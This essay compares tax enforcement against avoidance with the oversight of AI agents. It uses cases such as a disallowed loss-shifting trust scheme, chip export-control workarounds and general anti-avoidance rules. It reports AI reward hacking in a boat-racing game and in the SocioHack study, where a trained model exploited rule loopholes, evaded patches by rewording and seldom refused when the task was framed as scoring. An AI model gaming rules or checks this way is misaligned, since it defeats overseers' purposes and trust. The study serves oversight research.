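# Regulating AI agents more capable than their regulators: lessons from enforcement against tax avoidance

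## The problem that tax enforcement and AI oversight share

Tax agencies check that people and companies pay the tax they legally owe, and recover the money when they do not. The agencies are often at a disadvantage. Taxpayers know their own affairs better than any official can, and the richest can pay for better analysis than a government salary buys. Their advisers can also redesign a scheme faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Governments now face a similar problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. If an agent reasons better than the officials who oversee it, those officials may be unable to follow what it did or why. Tax agencies have dealt with more capable opponents for about a century, and their record is evidence about which kinds of rules remain effective against them.

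### What a tax agency does

In the United States the agency is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its work starts with the return, a form on which the taxpayer reports income, claims deductions and calculates the tax due. In fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats*, the agency collected $5.3 trillion and processed 271.4 million returns and other forms. It closed 497,621 audits, fewer than two per thousand of those documents, and its auditors recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, about half a percent of what it collected. So the IRS relies mostly on taxpayers' own figures and audits a small share of them.

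The IRS picks some returns for audit with a statistical formula that compares each return with norms for similar returns, which the agency builds by auditing a random sample. A letter then tells the taxpayer which records the auditor needs. The auditor reviews them, proposes changes and explains the reasons. Most taxpayers agree and the case ends there, according to the IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process*. Those who disagree can ask for a conference with the auditor's manager, appeal within the agency or go to court. This process depends on someone at the agency being able to recognise a problem once they have the right records.

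### Evasion, avoidance and planning

Tax evasion means paying less tax than the law requires, usually by hiding or misstating facts, as when a landlord leaves rent off a tax return. Tax avoidance means reducing tax through arrangements that fit the wording of the law, whether or not they fit its purpose. That broad definition includes many arrangements that nobody objects to, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax agency, uses the word more narrowly. HMRC's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) classes saving in a tax-exempt account or claiming relief on a capital investment as tax planning, because Parliament created those reliefs for that use. It defines avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage "that Parliament never intended", often through artificial transactions that serve little other purpose. HMRC's *Avoidance Handling Process*, a manual for its staff, has the same test.

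Because an evader's return is false, an investigator can usually settle the case by establishing the true facts. In an avoidance case, the agency can have every document and still have to argue about what the law was meant to do.

Avoidance is a small part of the tax gap by official measures. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) puts the gap, the difference between tax due and tax collected, at £59.2 billion for 2024–25, or 6.4% of the total due. The previous year's edition, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025), attributes 1% of the 2023–24 gap to avoidance, 14% to evasion and 31% to failure to take reasonable care. The 1% probably understates the revenue lost to clever arrangements. HMRC calls the breakdown illustrative and bases it partly on expert judgement. It counts disagreements over legal interpretation separately, at 12%. Its estimates for income and corporation tax also rest largely on its own enquiries,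 which miss schemes that investigators failed to recognise.

### A running example

Suppose a foreign investor who pays no US tax bought an asset, perhaps a bundle of bad loans, for $100 million, and it is now worth $20 million. The $80 million loss is real. The investor has no use for a US tax deduction for that loss, but a wealthy US taxpayer would want it.

Tax law measures a gain or loss against the owner's "basis" in an asset, which is roughly what the owner paid. An ordinary sale would not help, since a buyer who pays $20 million gets a basis of $20 million. The scheme therefore has to deliver the asset to the American with the old $100 million basis still attached. It goes like this:

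1. The investor puts the asset into a trust. Under a rule for transfers into trusts, the trust takes over the investor's basis of $100 million.
2. The US taxpayer pays the trust about $20 million and receives certificates that make the taxpayer a beneficiary.
3. The trustee creates a sub-trust for this taxpayer alone and moves the asset into it, supposedly with the same $100 million basis.
4. The taxpayer receives a power to take the sub-trust's property or income at will. Tax law treats a person with that power as the owner, so the sub-trust's gains and losses go on the taxpayer's own return.
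5. The sub-trust sells the asset for $20 million, and the taxpayer deducts a loss of $80 million.

The taxpayer paid $20 million for something worth $20 million and so has lost nothing. At a 37% tax rate, the deduction saves $29.6 million if the taxpayer has at least $80 million of other income to set it against.

The numbers are scaled up from a case in Shelter Check, a dataset of tax schemes that Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme built to test AI models in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). The steps match those in a public IRS notice, *Distressed Asset Trust (DAT) Transaction* (2008). McEowen's *Certain Transfers to Trusts Are Listed Transactions* gives a tax-exempt organisation as another possible starting owner, since the scheme only needs someone with a loss and no US tax to set it against.

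In that notice the IRS rejected the deduction and made the scheme a "listed transaction", which means that the IRS has identified it as tax avoidance and its users must report it. The scheme is still on the IRS's *Listed transactions in chronological order*. Promoters had earlier done much the same thing with partnerships, until Congress changed the law in October 2004 so that only the partner who contributed an asset could use the loss built into it. They then replaced the partnership with a trust, and the IRS issued its notice on the trust version in February 2008, more than three years after the change in the law.

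The IRS also had several fallback arguments. It might contend that the taxpayer had simply bought the asset, that the trust was legally a partnership and so fell under the 2004 fix, that nobody had entered the deal for profit, or that the deal lacked economic substance, meaning that it did not really change anyone's economic position apart from the tax saved. The number of fallback arguments suggests that no single written rule plainly forbade the scheme.

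### Where the comparison with AI comes from

The security technologist Bruce Schneier linked tax avoidance to AI in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He compared the tax code to software: loopholes are its bugs, avoidance schemes exploit them, and tax lawyers and accountants act as its hackers. He expected AI systems to search for loopholes in many kinds of rules, much faster than people can. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have since reported that a model devised a tax strategy that appears to be new.

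*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies to law what AI safety researchers call misspecification, a difference between the goal that designers write down and the one they have in mind. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure. The trained system drove in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses over and over while crashing into other boats, and never finished the course. The misspecified goal had led to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in training in a way its designers did not intend.

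Laws fail in the same way when they rely on a stand-in for their purpose and the stand-in does not match it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so it was never technically "in orbit". The 2004 tax fix has the same weakness, because Congress wrote it about partnerships when it was concerned about any vehicle that passes a loss to someone who never bore it. *The governance misspecification problem* argues that AI is especially prone to such failures, because even the people who build the most advanced systems have a poor understanding of how they work, and rule-writers have to rely on rough stand-ins.

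*Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), starts from a different relationship, the one between an agent and the person it serves. Kolt draws on the economics of principals and agents, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose aims may differ. The principal often knows less than the agent. A user may not know what an AI agent can do before it starts work, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did the job well or ethically. The law requires human agents to tell their principals important facts that they know or should know, but it is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent "knows". Kolt also treats a shortage of skill as a separate problem from a shortage of information, and doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as usual on agents that make decisions at great speed and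 scale in ways nobody can interpret.

A user, however, chooses an agent and can stop using it, while a regulator has to deal with whatever agents other people deploy, just as the IRS has to deal with whoever files a return. In this respect, tax enforcement is a closer model for AI oversight than employment is.

### Who is regulated

Three parties matter in the AI case: the developer, the company that trains the model; the deployer, the business that puts an agent to work; and the agent, the system that acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act in detail. The Act divides duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

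An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine or imprison it, and any penalty has to fall on a company or a human being. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but if they were larger, someone would have to decide how to divide the loss between the developer and the business that let the agent handle money.

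The comparison with tax is weakest here. Someone on the taxpayer's side understood the trust scheme, even if only the promoter who sold it, and the law could require that person to explain it. An AI agent may arrive at an equally effective plan that nobody at the developer or the deployer understands, which would make a duty to explain much less useful.

### Three gaps

Regulators can be behind in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they need different remedies.

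An **information gap** exists when the regulator lacks facts that the regulated party has. For example, a tax authority may not know about rent that a landlord hasn't reported. Similarly, an AI developer might learn from internal tests that its agent sometimes works around restrictions, while the regulator never sees the results.

An **analytic gap** exists when the regulator has the facts but cannot work out what they mean. An auditor who came across the trust scheme before 2008 might have had the genuine trust agreement, certificates and record of the sale, and still not have seen that together they moved a foreigner's loss onto an American's tax return. Similarly, a regulator of AI could have a complete copy of a model and be unable to tell from it how the model will behave.

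This gap is likely to grow as AI models overtake human specialists in more fields. Mathematics is relatively easy to oversee, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no human could have found it. No comparable check exists for a tax scheme or an agent's business plan.

A **capacity gap** exists when the regulator could do the analysis but lacks the staff, money or time. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the agency audited 6.6% of individual returns reporting income of $10 million or more for tax year 2021, and 0.9% of those reporting between $1 million and $5 million. *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026), a review of the 2025 figures by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts 7,495 corporate audits, about 1.5% of all audits closed. They produced roughly 45% of the additional tax that auditors recommended, an average of $1.6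 million each. More corporate audits would probably pay for themselves, though presumably at a lower rate of return, since the agency tries to pick the best cases first. In AI oversight, an office that needs a week to reconstruct what one agent did could not keep up with thousands of agents a day. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions that governments are struggling to provide.

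Analytic and capacity gaps are easy to confuse because in both cases the regulator has the files but no answer. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the best available specialist all the files and plenty of time. If the specialist would find the answer, the regulator has a capacity gap, and a bigger budget would help. If not, the gap is analytic, and hiring more people of the same ability will do little. A gap can also change type. Once the IRS had worked out how the trust scheme operated, it still had to find the people who had used it, which requires information and staff.

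A remedy for one gap can make another worse. A duty to report more facts narrows the information gap, but it also sends more material to an agency that may already have too few staff to read it, and it doesn't help officials who cannot interpret what they receive. Each tool in tax enforcement, from audits and bank reports to penalties and minimum taxes, should therefore be judged by which of these gaps it closes and whether it would still work if the analytic gap never closed.

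## How written rules are gamed

Most tax enforcement starts from written rules, and people find ways around them in a fairly regular cycle. A legislature writes a rule, usually based on something officials can measure. Someone finds a way to get the forbidden result through permitted steps. Advisers sell the method to other clients, and rivals copy it. Officials notice and change the rule, and the search for a way around it starts again. The trust scheme came from the second round of such a cycle, after Congress had closed the partnership version.

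The harm from gaming rules depends on how quickly avoiders find loopholes and officials close them. If avoiders need a month to find a loophole and officials need a year to close it, avoiders will have one to use most of the time, even though officials eventually close every loophole.

### A tax case in progress

AQR Capital Management, an American investment firm, has popularised "tax-aware" funds. In the basic version, an investor who expects a large taxable gain, say from selling a business, opens an account that buys some shares and bets against others, often with borrowed money. Whether the market rises or falls, some of these positions will lose money. The manager closes the losing positions, so the investor can deduct the losses from the expected gain, and keeps the winning ones open, because gains are taxed only on sale. If the investor dies still holding the winning positions, their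 cost for tax purposes is reset to market value for the heirs, and nobody owes income tax on the earlier growth.

Institutional Investor quotes Nate Koppikar, a hedge fund manager, who found a projection in AQR's marketing material that net capital losses over ten years would total 723% of the money invested. Koppikar is betting against the shares of a company that owns part of AQR, so he has a reason to make the product look bad.

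AQR's Delphi Plus fund goes further by aiming to produce ordinary losses, which investors can deduct from salaries and business income as well as from investment gains. The accounting firm RSM estimates that pairing ordinary losses with gains taxed at the lower capital gains rate could cut an investor's tax rate by 13 percentage points.

One tax avoidance technique uses currency forwards, which are contracts to exchange currencies later at a fixed price. A forward normally produces ordinary gains or losses, but on the day of the contract the holder can elect to have them treated as capital gains or losses. A fund that enters several forwards in the morning can see by the evening which are ahead and make the election only for those. Suppose one contract is up $10 million and another is down $10 million. The fund has made nothing, but its investors report a capital gain of $10 million and an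 ordinary loss of $10 million. If their tax rates on the two differ by 13 percentage points, they save $1.3 million.

The route has spread quickly. Tax-aware funds that combine bets for and against shares have attracted more than $150 billion in three years, according to industry estimates in Hedgeweek's *IRS signals potential crackdown on AQR-linked tax-aware trading*. A former AQR principal founded Quantinno, which now runs $48.4 billion in such strategies. Hedgeweek's *AQR’s tax-efficient hedge fund strategy faces US Treasury scrutiny* reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan Asset Management and AllianceBernstein were developing their own products. By then Delphi Plus held $7.6 billion, after more than doubling in the first nine months of the year.

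In the government's first response, Kevin Salinger, a tax official at the US Treasury, warned investors to be careful of offers that looked unusually attractive, but he named no firm and announced no new rule, Hedgeweek reported. At the end of September the Treasury and the IRS issued Notice 2026-62, which describes the currency election and two related techniques as potentially abusive. One of the related techniques is to pair a currency forward with an offsetting futures contract that is taxed differently. The other is to end some swap contracts early and leave others to run. The notice changes no existing rule and makes nothing a listed transaction, according to *AQR's $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026), though the two agencies warn in it that later guidance could apply retroactively.

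A ruling issued alongside the notice was more definite, but it dealt with a different product. In that product, an investor whose shares have risen in value contributes them to an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The ETF then gives those shares to a bank that had contributed cash or other securities. The investor now has an interest in a different portfolio and has paid no tax on the gain. The IRS ruled that when these steps follow a single plan, the investor has really made a taxable swap with the bank.

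Speck (2026), in *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, thinks the government has a strong case on the facts it chose but a much weaker one at the margins. Planners may change the timing of the steps and avoid formal commitments so that the steps no longer look like one plan. The government's notice also leaves open how it would treat an investor who contributes shares that suit the ETF's strategy and that the ETF expects to keep, which gives planners a fair idea of how to design the next version. Speck reports that the industry is already testing such distinctions.

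Officials had described these techniques in print, so it is hard to blame the delay on a failure to understand them. Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor at New York University, told Institutional Investor in the spring that the IRS had shown little willingness to crack down on loopholes. He also said that the Treasury and the IRS had created part of the opening themselves by exempting trading funds from a limit on the losses that passive investors can deduct. Closing loopholes can also affect other traders. Industry lawyers warn that new rules on derivatives could disrupt ordinary trading in the wider swaps market, Hedgeweek reported. AQR maintains that it designs its strategies mainly for investment returns, and has said that it modifies them to comply with new guidance, which continues the cycle.

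### Chips designed to fit under a threshold

US export controls on AI chips have gone through the same cycle several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips sold to China if they exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one, set at 600 gigabytes per second, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections delay the whole group.

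Within about a month Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the restricted A100 but a connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of a newer chip, followed. The Commerce Department responded about a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the connection test and relying on processing performance. It set a main threshold of 4,800 on an index that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and lower thresholds for some other chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, a combination better suited to running a finished model than to training one. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

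Meanwhile Chinese companies had got around the controls without a special chip, by renting computing time in data centres in other countries, such as Indonesia. The controls applied to where a chip went and did little to restrict who used it remotely. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, four years after the first controls, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

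Nobody had to hide anything to use these routes, and Nvidia advertised what its new chips could do. Smuggling restricted chips, by contrast, would be the equivalent of tax evasion. The regulator also had an unusually easy job, because there was one dominant supplier with a handful of products, and any engineer could check their specifications. A regulator of AI agents would have to follow many more actors, whose actions are harder to measure.

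But the thresholds had some effect. The A800 was worse than the A100 when many were used together, and the H20 was much weaker than the chips it replaced. Avoiding a rule often means accepting something inferior, so a rule can do some good even while people game it.

### Rules and standards

An obvious response is to replace precise rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with what lawyers call standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He saw timing as the main difference between them. Officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards.

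A rule costs more to write than a standard, because officials have to think through the cases in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because people have to guess how a court would rule and courts have to decide each case. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the conduct is common, but not when it is rare. If a precise rule costs an extra $1 million to write, and each case under a standard costs an extra $10,000 to decide, the rule becomes cheaper after 100 cases.

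Tax law consists mostly of rules, partly because millions of people claim the same deductions every year. But designers of avoidance schemes look for combinations that the drafters did not consider, and a precise rule shows them exactly where they can stop. A standard leaves them unsure whether a scheme will work, but it also leaves honest taxpayers unsure. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), doubt that rules are so predictable, since people also argue afterwards about what a detailed rule means.

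Many tax provisions combine a mechanical test with a broader clause aimed at abuse. The law firm Winthrop describes a recent US Tax Court case about a trader who held Swiss shares and bet against a similar group of shares through a swap. Certain tax benefits on dividends are available only to investors who bear the risk of owning the shares, which someone with an offsetting bet does not. Under the regulation's mechanical test, a bet counts as offsetting if the two groups of shares overlap by at least 70%, and the trader stayed below that. The court still ruled against the trader under the anti-abuse clause, because the two positions were likely to move together and a principal purpose of the plan was a tax saving far larger than the expected profit.

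The backstop worked, but slowly. The court decided the case in August 2026. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break*, which appears to concern the same ruling, reports over $170 million in deductions and over $25 million in tax credits, all for 2012.

Better AI strengthens the case for standards, because it can search any published rule for gaps. But it also weakens standards. Kaplow's reasoning favours them when cases are few, and inexpensive legal analysis could produce thousands of different workarounds, each with a plausible defence that a court has to hear while the conduct continues. The regulator would then lack the capacity to handle all the cases, in addition to any disadvantage it has in analysing them.

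One proposal is to have AI systems predict how judges would apply a standard, so that everyone knows in advance what it allows. This would help honest taxpayers, but a fully predictable standard would have much the same weakness as a rule, because avoiders could use the predictions to find the most aggressive plan that a judge would still accept.

### The costs that hold avoidance back

Even with clear lines to work around, most people do not use elaborate schemes, and the main reason is cost. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), analyses how companies exploit differences between what a deal does economically and how the law treats it, and what limits them. Four of the limits are costs:

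| Cost | What it covers | Probable effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Advice, contracts, borrowing and fees | Lowers the cost of advice and drafting, but not of borrowing or collateral |
| Information | Finding a route, and finding partners who will keep their side of the deal | Lowers the cost of searching the law a great deal, and of checking partners somewhat |
| Opacity | The difficulty that lenders, investors and managers have in understanding a complicated structure | Could go either way |
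| Agency | The risk that an adviser sells a scheme for the fee when it does not suit the client | Could go either way |

It is less clear that AI lowers the last two of the four. A client could ask a model to explain a structure or check an adviser's work. But if the client relies on a plan that only the model understands, the structure is as opaque as before, and the client has replaced an untrustworthy adviser with a system that may be no easier to supervise.

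Some transaction costs come from the physical or financial world and will remain. The trust scheme needs a foreigner with a real loss. AQR's most aggressive accounts need positions worth up to six times the investor's money, according to Koppikar, and a broker willing to carry those positions. Institutional Investor reported that in February 2026 the brokerage Fidelity stopped financial advisers from placing new client money in such accounts on its platform. The restriction came months before the Treasury published anything about the strategy, and Fidelity attributed it to managing growth.

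Schemes whose main expense was expert time will probably change the most. Parts of the law work only because paying a lawyer to get around them costs more than complying. If that legal work becomes nearly free, people with ordinary incomes can afford schemes that only the rich could buy before, and an agency that used to watch a few thousand wealthy taxpayers will have to watch everyone.

### An experiment with trained models

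So far, people have done most of the searching for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model would learn to exploit rules without being asked to. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed, including a US rule on when company insiders may trade shares. The researchers removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. An AI model wrote another 20, each with a deliberate loophole, and people edited them. The last 20 retell those same cases in invented worlds.

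The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. In each round it read the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches so far, and wrote a group of plans in plain language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated each plan by translating it into actions from a fixed list, working out their consequences and calculating a score. The model in training had no access to the list or the workings of the simulation.

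A plan that violated a patch or made no sense earned nothing. Any other plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. Training then pushed the model towards plans that had earned more than the group average. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful exploit and added it to the rules that the model's later plans had to follow.

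Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that leave the model unchanged. Recall is the percentage of patches in the answer key whose matching loophole a method found. Precision is the percentage of a method's strategies that matched any patch.

| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, planted | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against patches | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
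| Plain repeated sampling | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

On the historical rules, training beat sampling the untrained model many times by only 7.5 points, so most of the ability was already there. In the invented worlds, repeated sampling beat training. The researchers attribute this to planted loopholes being used up quickly, whereas real regulations have several weaknesses, so continued searching finds more. But the training did generalize. At its best, a model trained only on the historical rules beat models trained directly on the other two sets by more than 15 points.

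The model may have reproduced some of the historical loopholes from its training data, since they are public knowledge. In a simulation of US drug patent law, it found the loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has only discussed closing. That order could be a natural order of discovery, or it could come from the well-documented history. The results in invented worlds suggest that memorization is not the whole explanation, although the loopholes there follow patterns that scholars had already described.

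The results of attempts to stop the behaviour are more worrying than the headline figure. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. In the three simulations where the researchers adjusted the training process, average recall fell from 0.70 to 0.57 at best. When they extended training from 10 rounds of patching to 100 in five simulations, the best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Later plans often repeated the old trick in the language of the patch. When the researchers showed the model its own loopholes and asked whether they were exploitative, it flagged 37%. Models often refused when asked directly to find loopholes, but almost never when the same task was presented as getting a high score.

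Both the simulator and the judge that matched strategies to patches were AI models. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample pairs, but it can give too much credit to broad plans. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten amendments in its answer key, partly because it listed many well-known tricks. The study covers five open-weight models and no closed frontier models, which are much more capable and may find more loopholes but may also have better safeguards. Most importantly for this comparison, no judge in the simulation could reject a plan because it defeated the purpose of a rule, which is the usual remedy in tax law. SocioHack therefore shows what happens when a regulator relies only on literal patches.

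*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) also offers some evidence from real law. It quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law, none of them previously recorded as far as they know. The researchers published only those they thought would do no serious harm. They also say that courts block most such exploits by the way they interpret the law, so it isn't clear how many would survive a lawsuit.

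### Whether AI favours the rule-maker or the avoider

The same tools can be used to comply with the law and to evade it. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, notes on an interview with the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, he treats this as inevitable because a system that can work out what the law requires can also work out how to get a forbidden result while staying within its text. TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code & the AI Power Shift* (2026) describes a similar symmetry. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, emphasizes speed, arguing that machines find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the rules' authors do.

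The argument that AI helps avoiders more than rule-makers starts with speed. Legislatures and courts are deliberately slow, so that people can object before a law binds them. Drafters may check a bill with this year's best model, but companies may have a better one by the time the law takes effect. Companies can also adopt new tools without a government department's procurement rules and caution. They can study a draft law because it is public, while keeping changes to their own conduct private. An avoider needs only one route that works, while the rule-maker has to find and close every route through a body of law so large that nobody has ever checked most of it for gaps.

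AI developers would have a further advantage over companies that avoid tax, which have to spend some of the money they save on better lawyers to keep ahead. A developer that escapes a limit on training can build a more capable model, which may itself be better at finding the next loophole.

The rule-maker, however, has advantages that no avoider can match, including the power to decide what counts as compliance. A legislature can amend a law, set up a specialist tribunal or put the burden of proof on the company. It can also replace a list of prohibited acts with a licensing system that forbids everything officials haven't permitted, which leaves much less room for creative compliance. A large state can outspend almost any private party on analysis, and could secure early access to the strongest models. It could then spend months searching a draft for loopholes before anyone else sees it,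 much as Microsoft, in Shapiro's account, used logic-based tools to catch faults in Windows drivers before they shipped.

These advantages are real but hard to use widely. Licensing is plausible for a few hundred large data centres, but much less so for every business that deploys an AI agent, because it would block a great deal of harmless activity. Regulators therefore look stronger against avoiders in narrow, high-stakes areas with few actors than in the rest of the law.

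Using AI to find loopholes faster would also help regulators less than it might seem, because much of the delay seems to come after officials have found a loophole, from consultation, drafting, politics and worry about innocent users. Nvidia openly offered the A800 for most of a year before the Commerce Department changed its threshold, and the Treasury has described the currency and swap techniques in print but has not yet closed them. Rule-makers could gain more by delegating power to an agency that can act within days, or by making patches retroactive so that being first no longer gives an advantage. The 2026 notice threatens retroactive changes, but it has not put investors off so far. Hedgeweek still found strong demand in late November, and AQR had introduced a share class with a performance fee of 25%, up from a previous maximum of 20%.

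## General anti-avoidance rules

Legislatures cannot close every loophole in advance, so many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which cancels the tax benefit of arrangements that follow the wording of tax law but abuse its purpose. A tax agency can use a GAAR against a scheme that nobody foresaw, a power that the simulated regulators in SocioHack lacked.

### Gregory v. Helvering

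American courts developed this kind of rule long before Congress wrote one. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company called United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on their value as a dividend.

Instead she set up a new company, Averill, on September 18. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued its own shares to Gregory. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which left her with a much smaller tax bill than a dividend would have.

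Gregory argued that she had done exactly what the statute described. It exempted shares that a shareholder received under a "plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization as a company's transfer of all or part of its assets to another company that the first company or its shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred assets to Averill, which Gregory controlled. The tax appeals board agreed with her.

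The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935. It accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits and that a tax motive does not disqualify a real reorganization. But it read the definition as covering only transfers made to reorganize a business, and Averill had no business and existed for six days. The court called the plan "a mere device" for getting the shares to Gregory.

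US judges still disagree about what the case established. On a narrow reading, the court only interpreted the word "reorganization" in one statute. On a broad reading, courts can disregard any transaction that fits the words of a tax law but defeats its purpose.

### Australia's two attempts

Section 260 of Australia's Income Tax Assessment Act 1936 was a broad rule that made an arrangement void against the tax commissioner if its purpose or effect was to avoid income tax. Taken literally, it might cover giving some shares to a spouse who pays a lower rate, so the courts had to limit it. In 1958 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that section 260 applied only if the steps themselves showed that people had arranged them in that way to avoid tax. It did not apply to ordinary business or family dealings.

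Australian judges then narrowed section 260 much further, holding that taxpayers did not break it by using a choice that the Act offered. In *Cridland* (1977), a university student had bought a tiny interest in a farming trust because the Act let farmers average their income over several years. About 5,000 students had done the same. The High Court allowed the arrangement. Nearly every avoidance scheme relies on choices that the law offers, so the exception took most schemes outside the rule. Section 260 also gave the commissioner no power to tax people on what they would have done instead, so cancelling an arrangement sometimes left nothing to tax.

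Parliament replaced it in 1981 with Part IVA. The commissioner must now identify a scheme and a tax benefit, and show that someone took part mainly to get that benefit. The last point depends on eight listed factors, including the scheme's timing, the difference between its form and its substance, and how it changed people's finances. Some taxpayers still won by arguing that without the tax benefit they would have done nothing, so they had not avoided any tax. Parliament amended the law in 2013 to block that argument.

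### Canada's three questions

Canada adopted its general anti-avoidance rule in 1988. To apply it, a court must decide whether there was a tax benefit, whether the transaction that produced it was an avoidance transaction, and whether that transaction was abusive. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Minister of National Revenue* (2011) illustrates all three steps.

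The Copthorne case was about paid-up capital, which is roughly the money that shareholders have put into a company. A company can return that money tax-free, but anything more counts as a dividend. When a parent company puts money into a subsidiary, the same money can count towards the capital of both, so the law cancels the subsidiary's capital if the two merge. Copthorne's owners avoided this by first selling the subsidiary to the company above its parent. This made the subsidiary and its former parent sister companies, so when they merged, the new company kept both amounts. It later paid a large sum to a foreign shareholder as a tax-free return of capital. According to *When Tax Avoidance is Abusive* (2012), a commentary on the case, the government treated $58,325,223 of that sum as a dividend.

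- **Tax benefit.** The court compared what happened with what the companies might reasonably have done if there had been no tax to save. They could have merged as parent and subsidiary, and would then have owed tax on the payment.
- **Avoidance transaction.** A transaction falls into this category if it produces a tax benefit and people did not carry it out primarily for a genuine non-tax reason. In a series of steps, one such step is enough. Copthorne argued that the sale of the subsidiary came before anyone had planned the later payment. The court held that it could look backwards as well as forwards when deciding which steps belong to a series.
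- **Abuse.** The court worked out why the law cancels a subsidiary's capital, and concluded that it is meant to stop owners from taking out tax-free more than they had put in. The sale defeated that purpose.

The third question is usually the hardest. In the same judgment, the court called the search for a purpose behind the words an "unusual duty", admitted that the GAAR creates some uncertainty, and described the rule as a last resort.

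### The British test and its panel

The United Kingdom adopted its rule only in 2013 and limited it to clear abuse. HMRC has to show that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement, and that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call the second requirement the double reasonableness test, because a judge who personally finds an arrangement unreasonable must also decide that nobody could reasonably disagree. The judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the law, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement exploited a shortcoming in the legislation.

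HMRC also has to consult an advisory panel of people from outside the agency, many of them tax professionals. Three members study each case and give an opinion, which is not binding, but a court that later hears the case must take it into account. In the first opinion, published in 2017, the panel found that a scheme to reward employees with gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action. Almost all of its opinions since then have also favoured HMRC.

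People disagreed from the start about how much the UK's general anti-abuse rule would change. Tax Research UK's *The argument that tax avoidance is legal is now dead and gone* (2013), a campaigner's blog post, quotes official guidance stating that Parliament had rejected the old idea that taxpayers may use any lawful means, however contrived. *The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule in tax*, an article written before the law passed, argues that the rule's limits also give Parliament's moral blessing to planning in "the centre ground". The rule has this effect because it covers only clear abuse, which implies that everything short of that is acceptable.

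### The American test and Liberty Global

Congress wrote the American economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction keeps its tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose apart from that tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit*, 2026). Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's opinion is no defence to the penalty.

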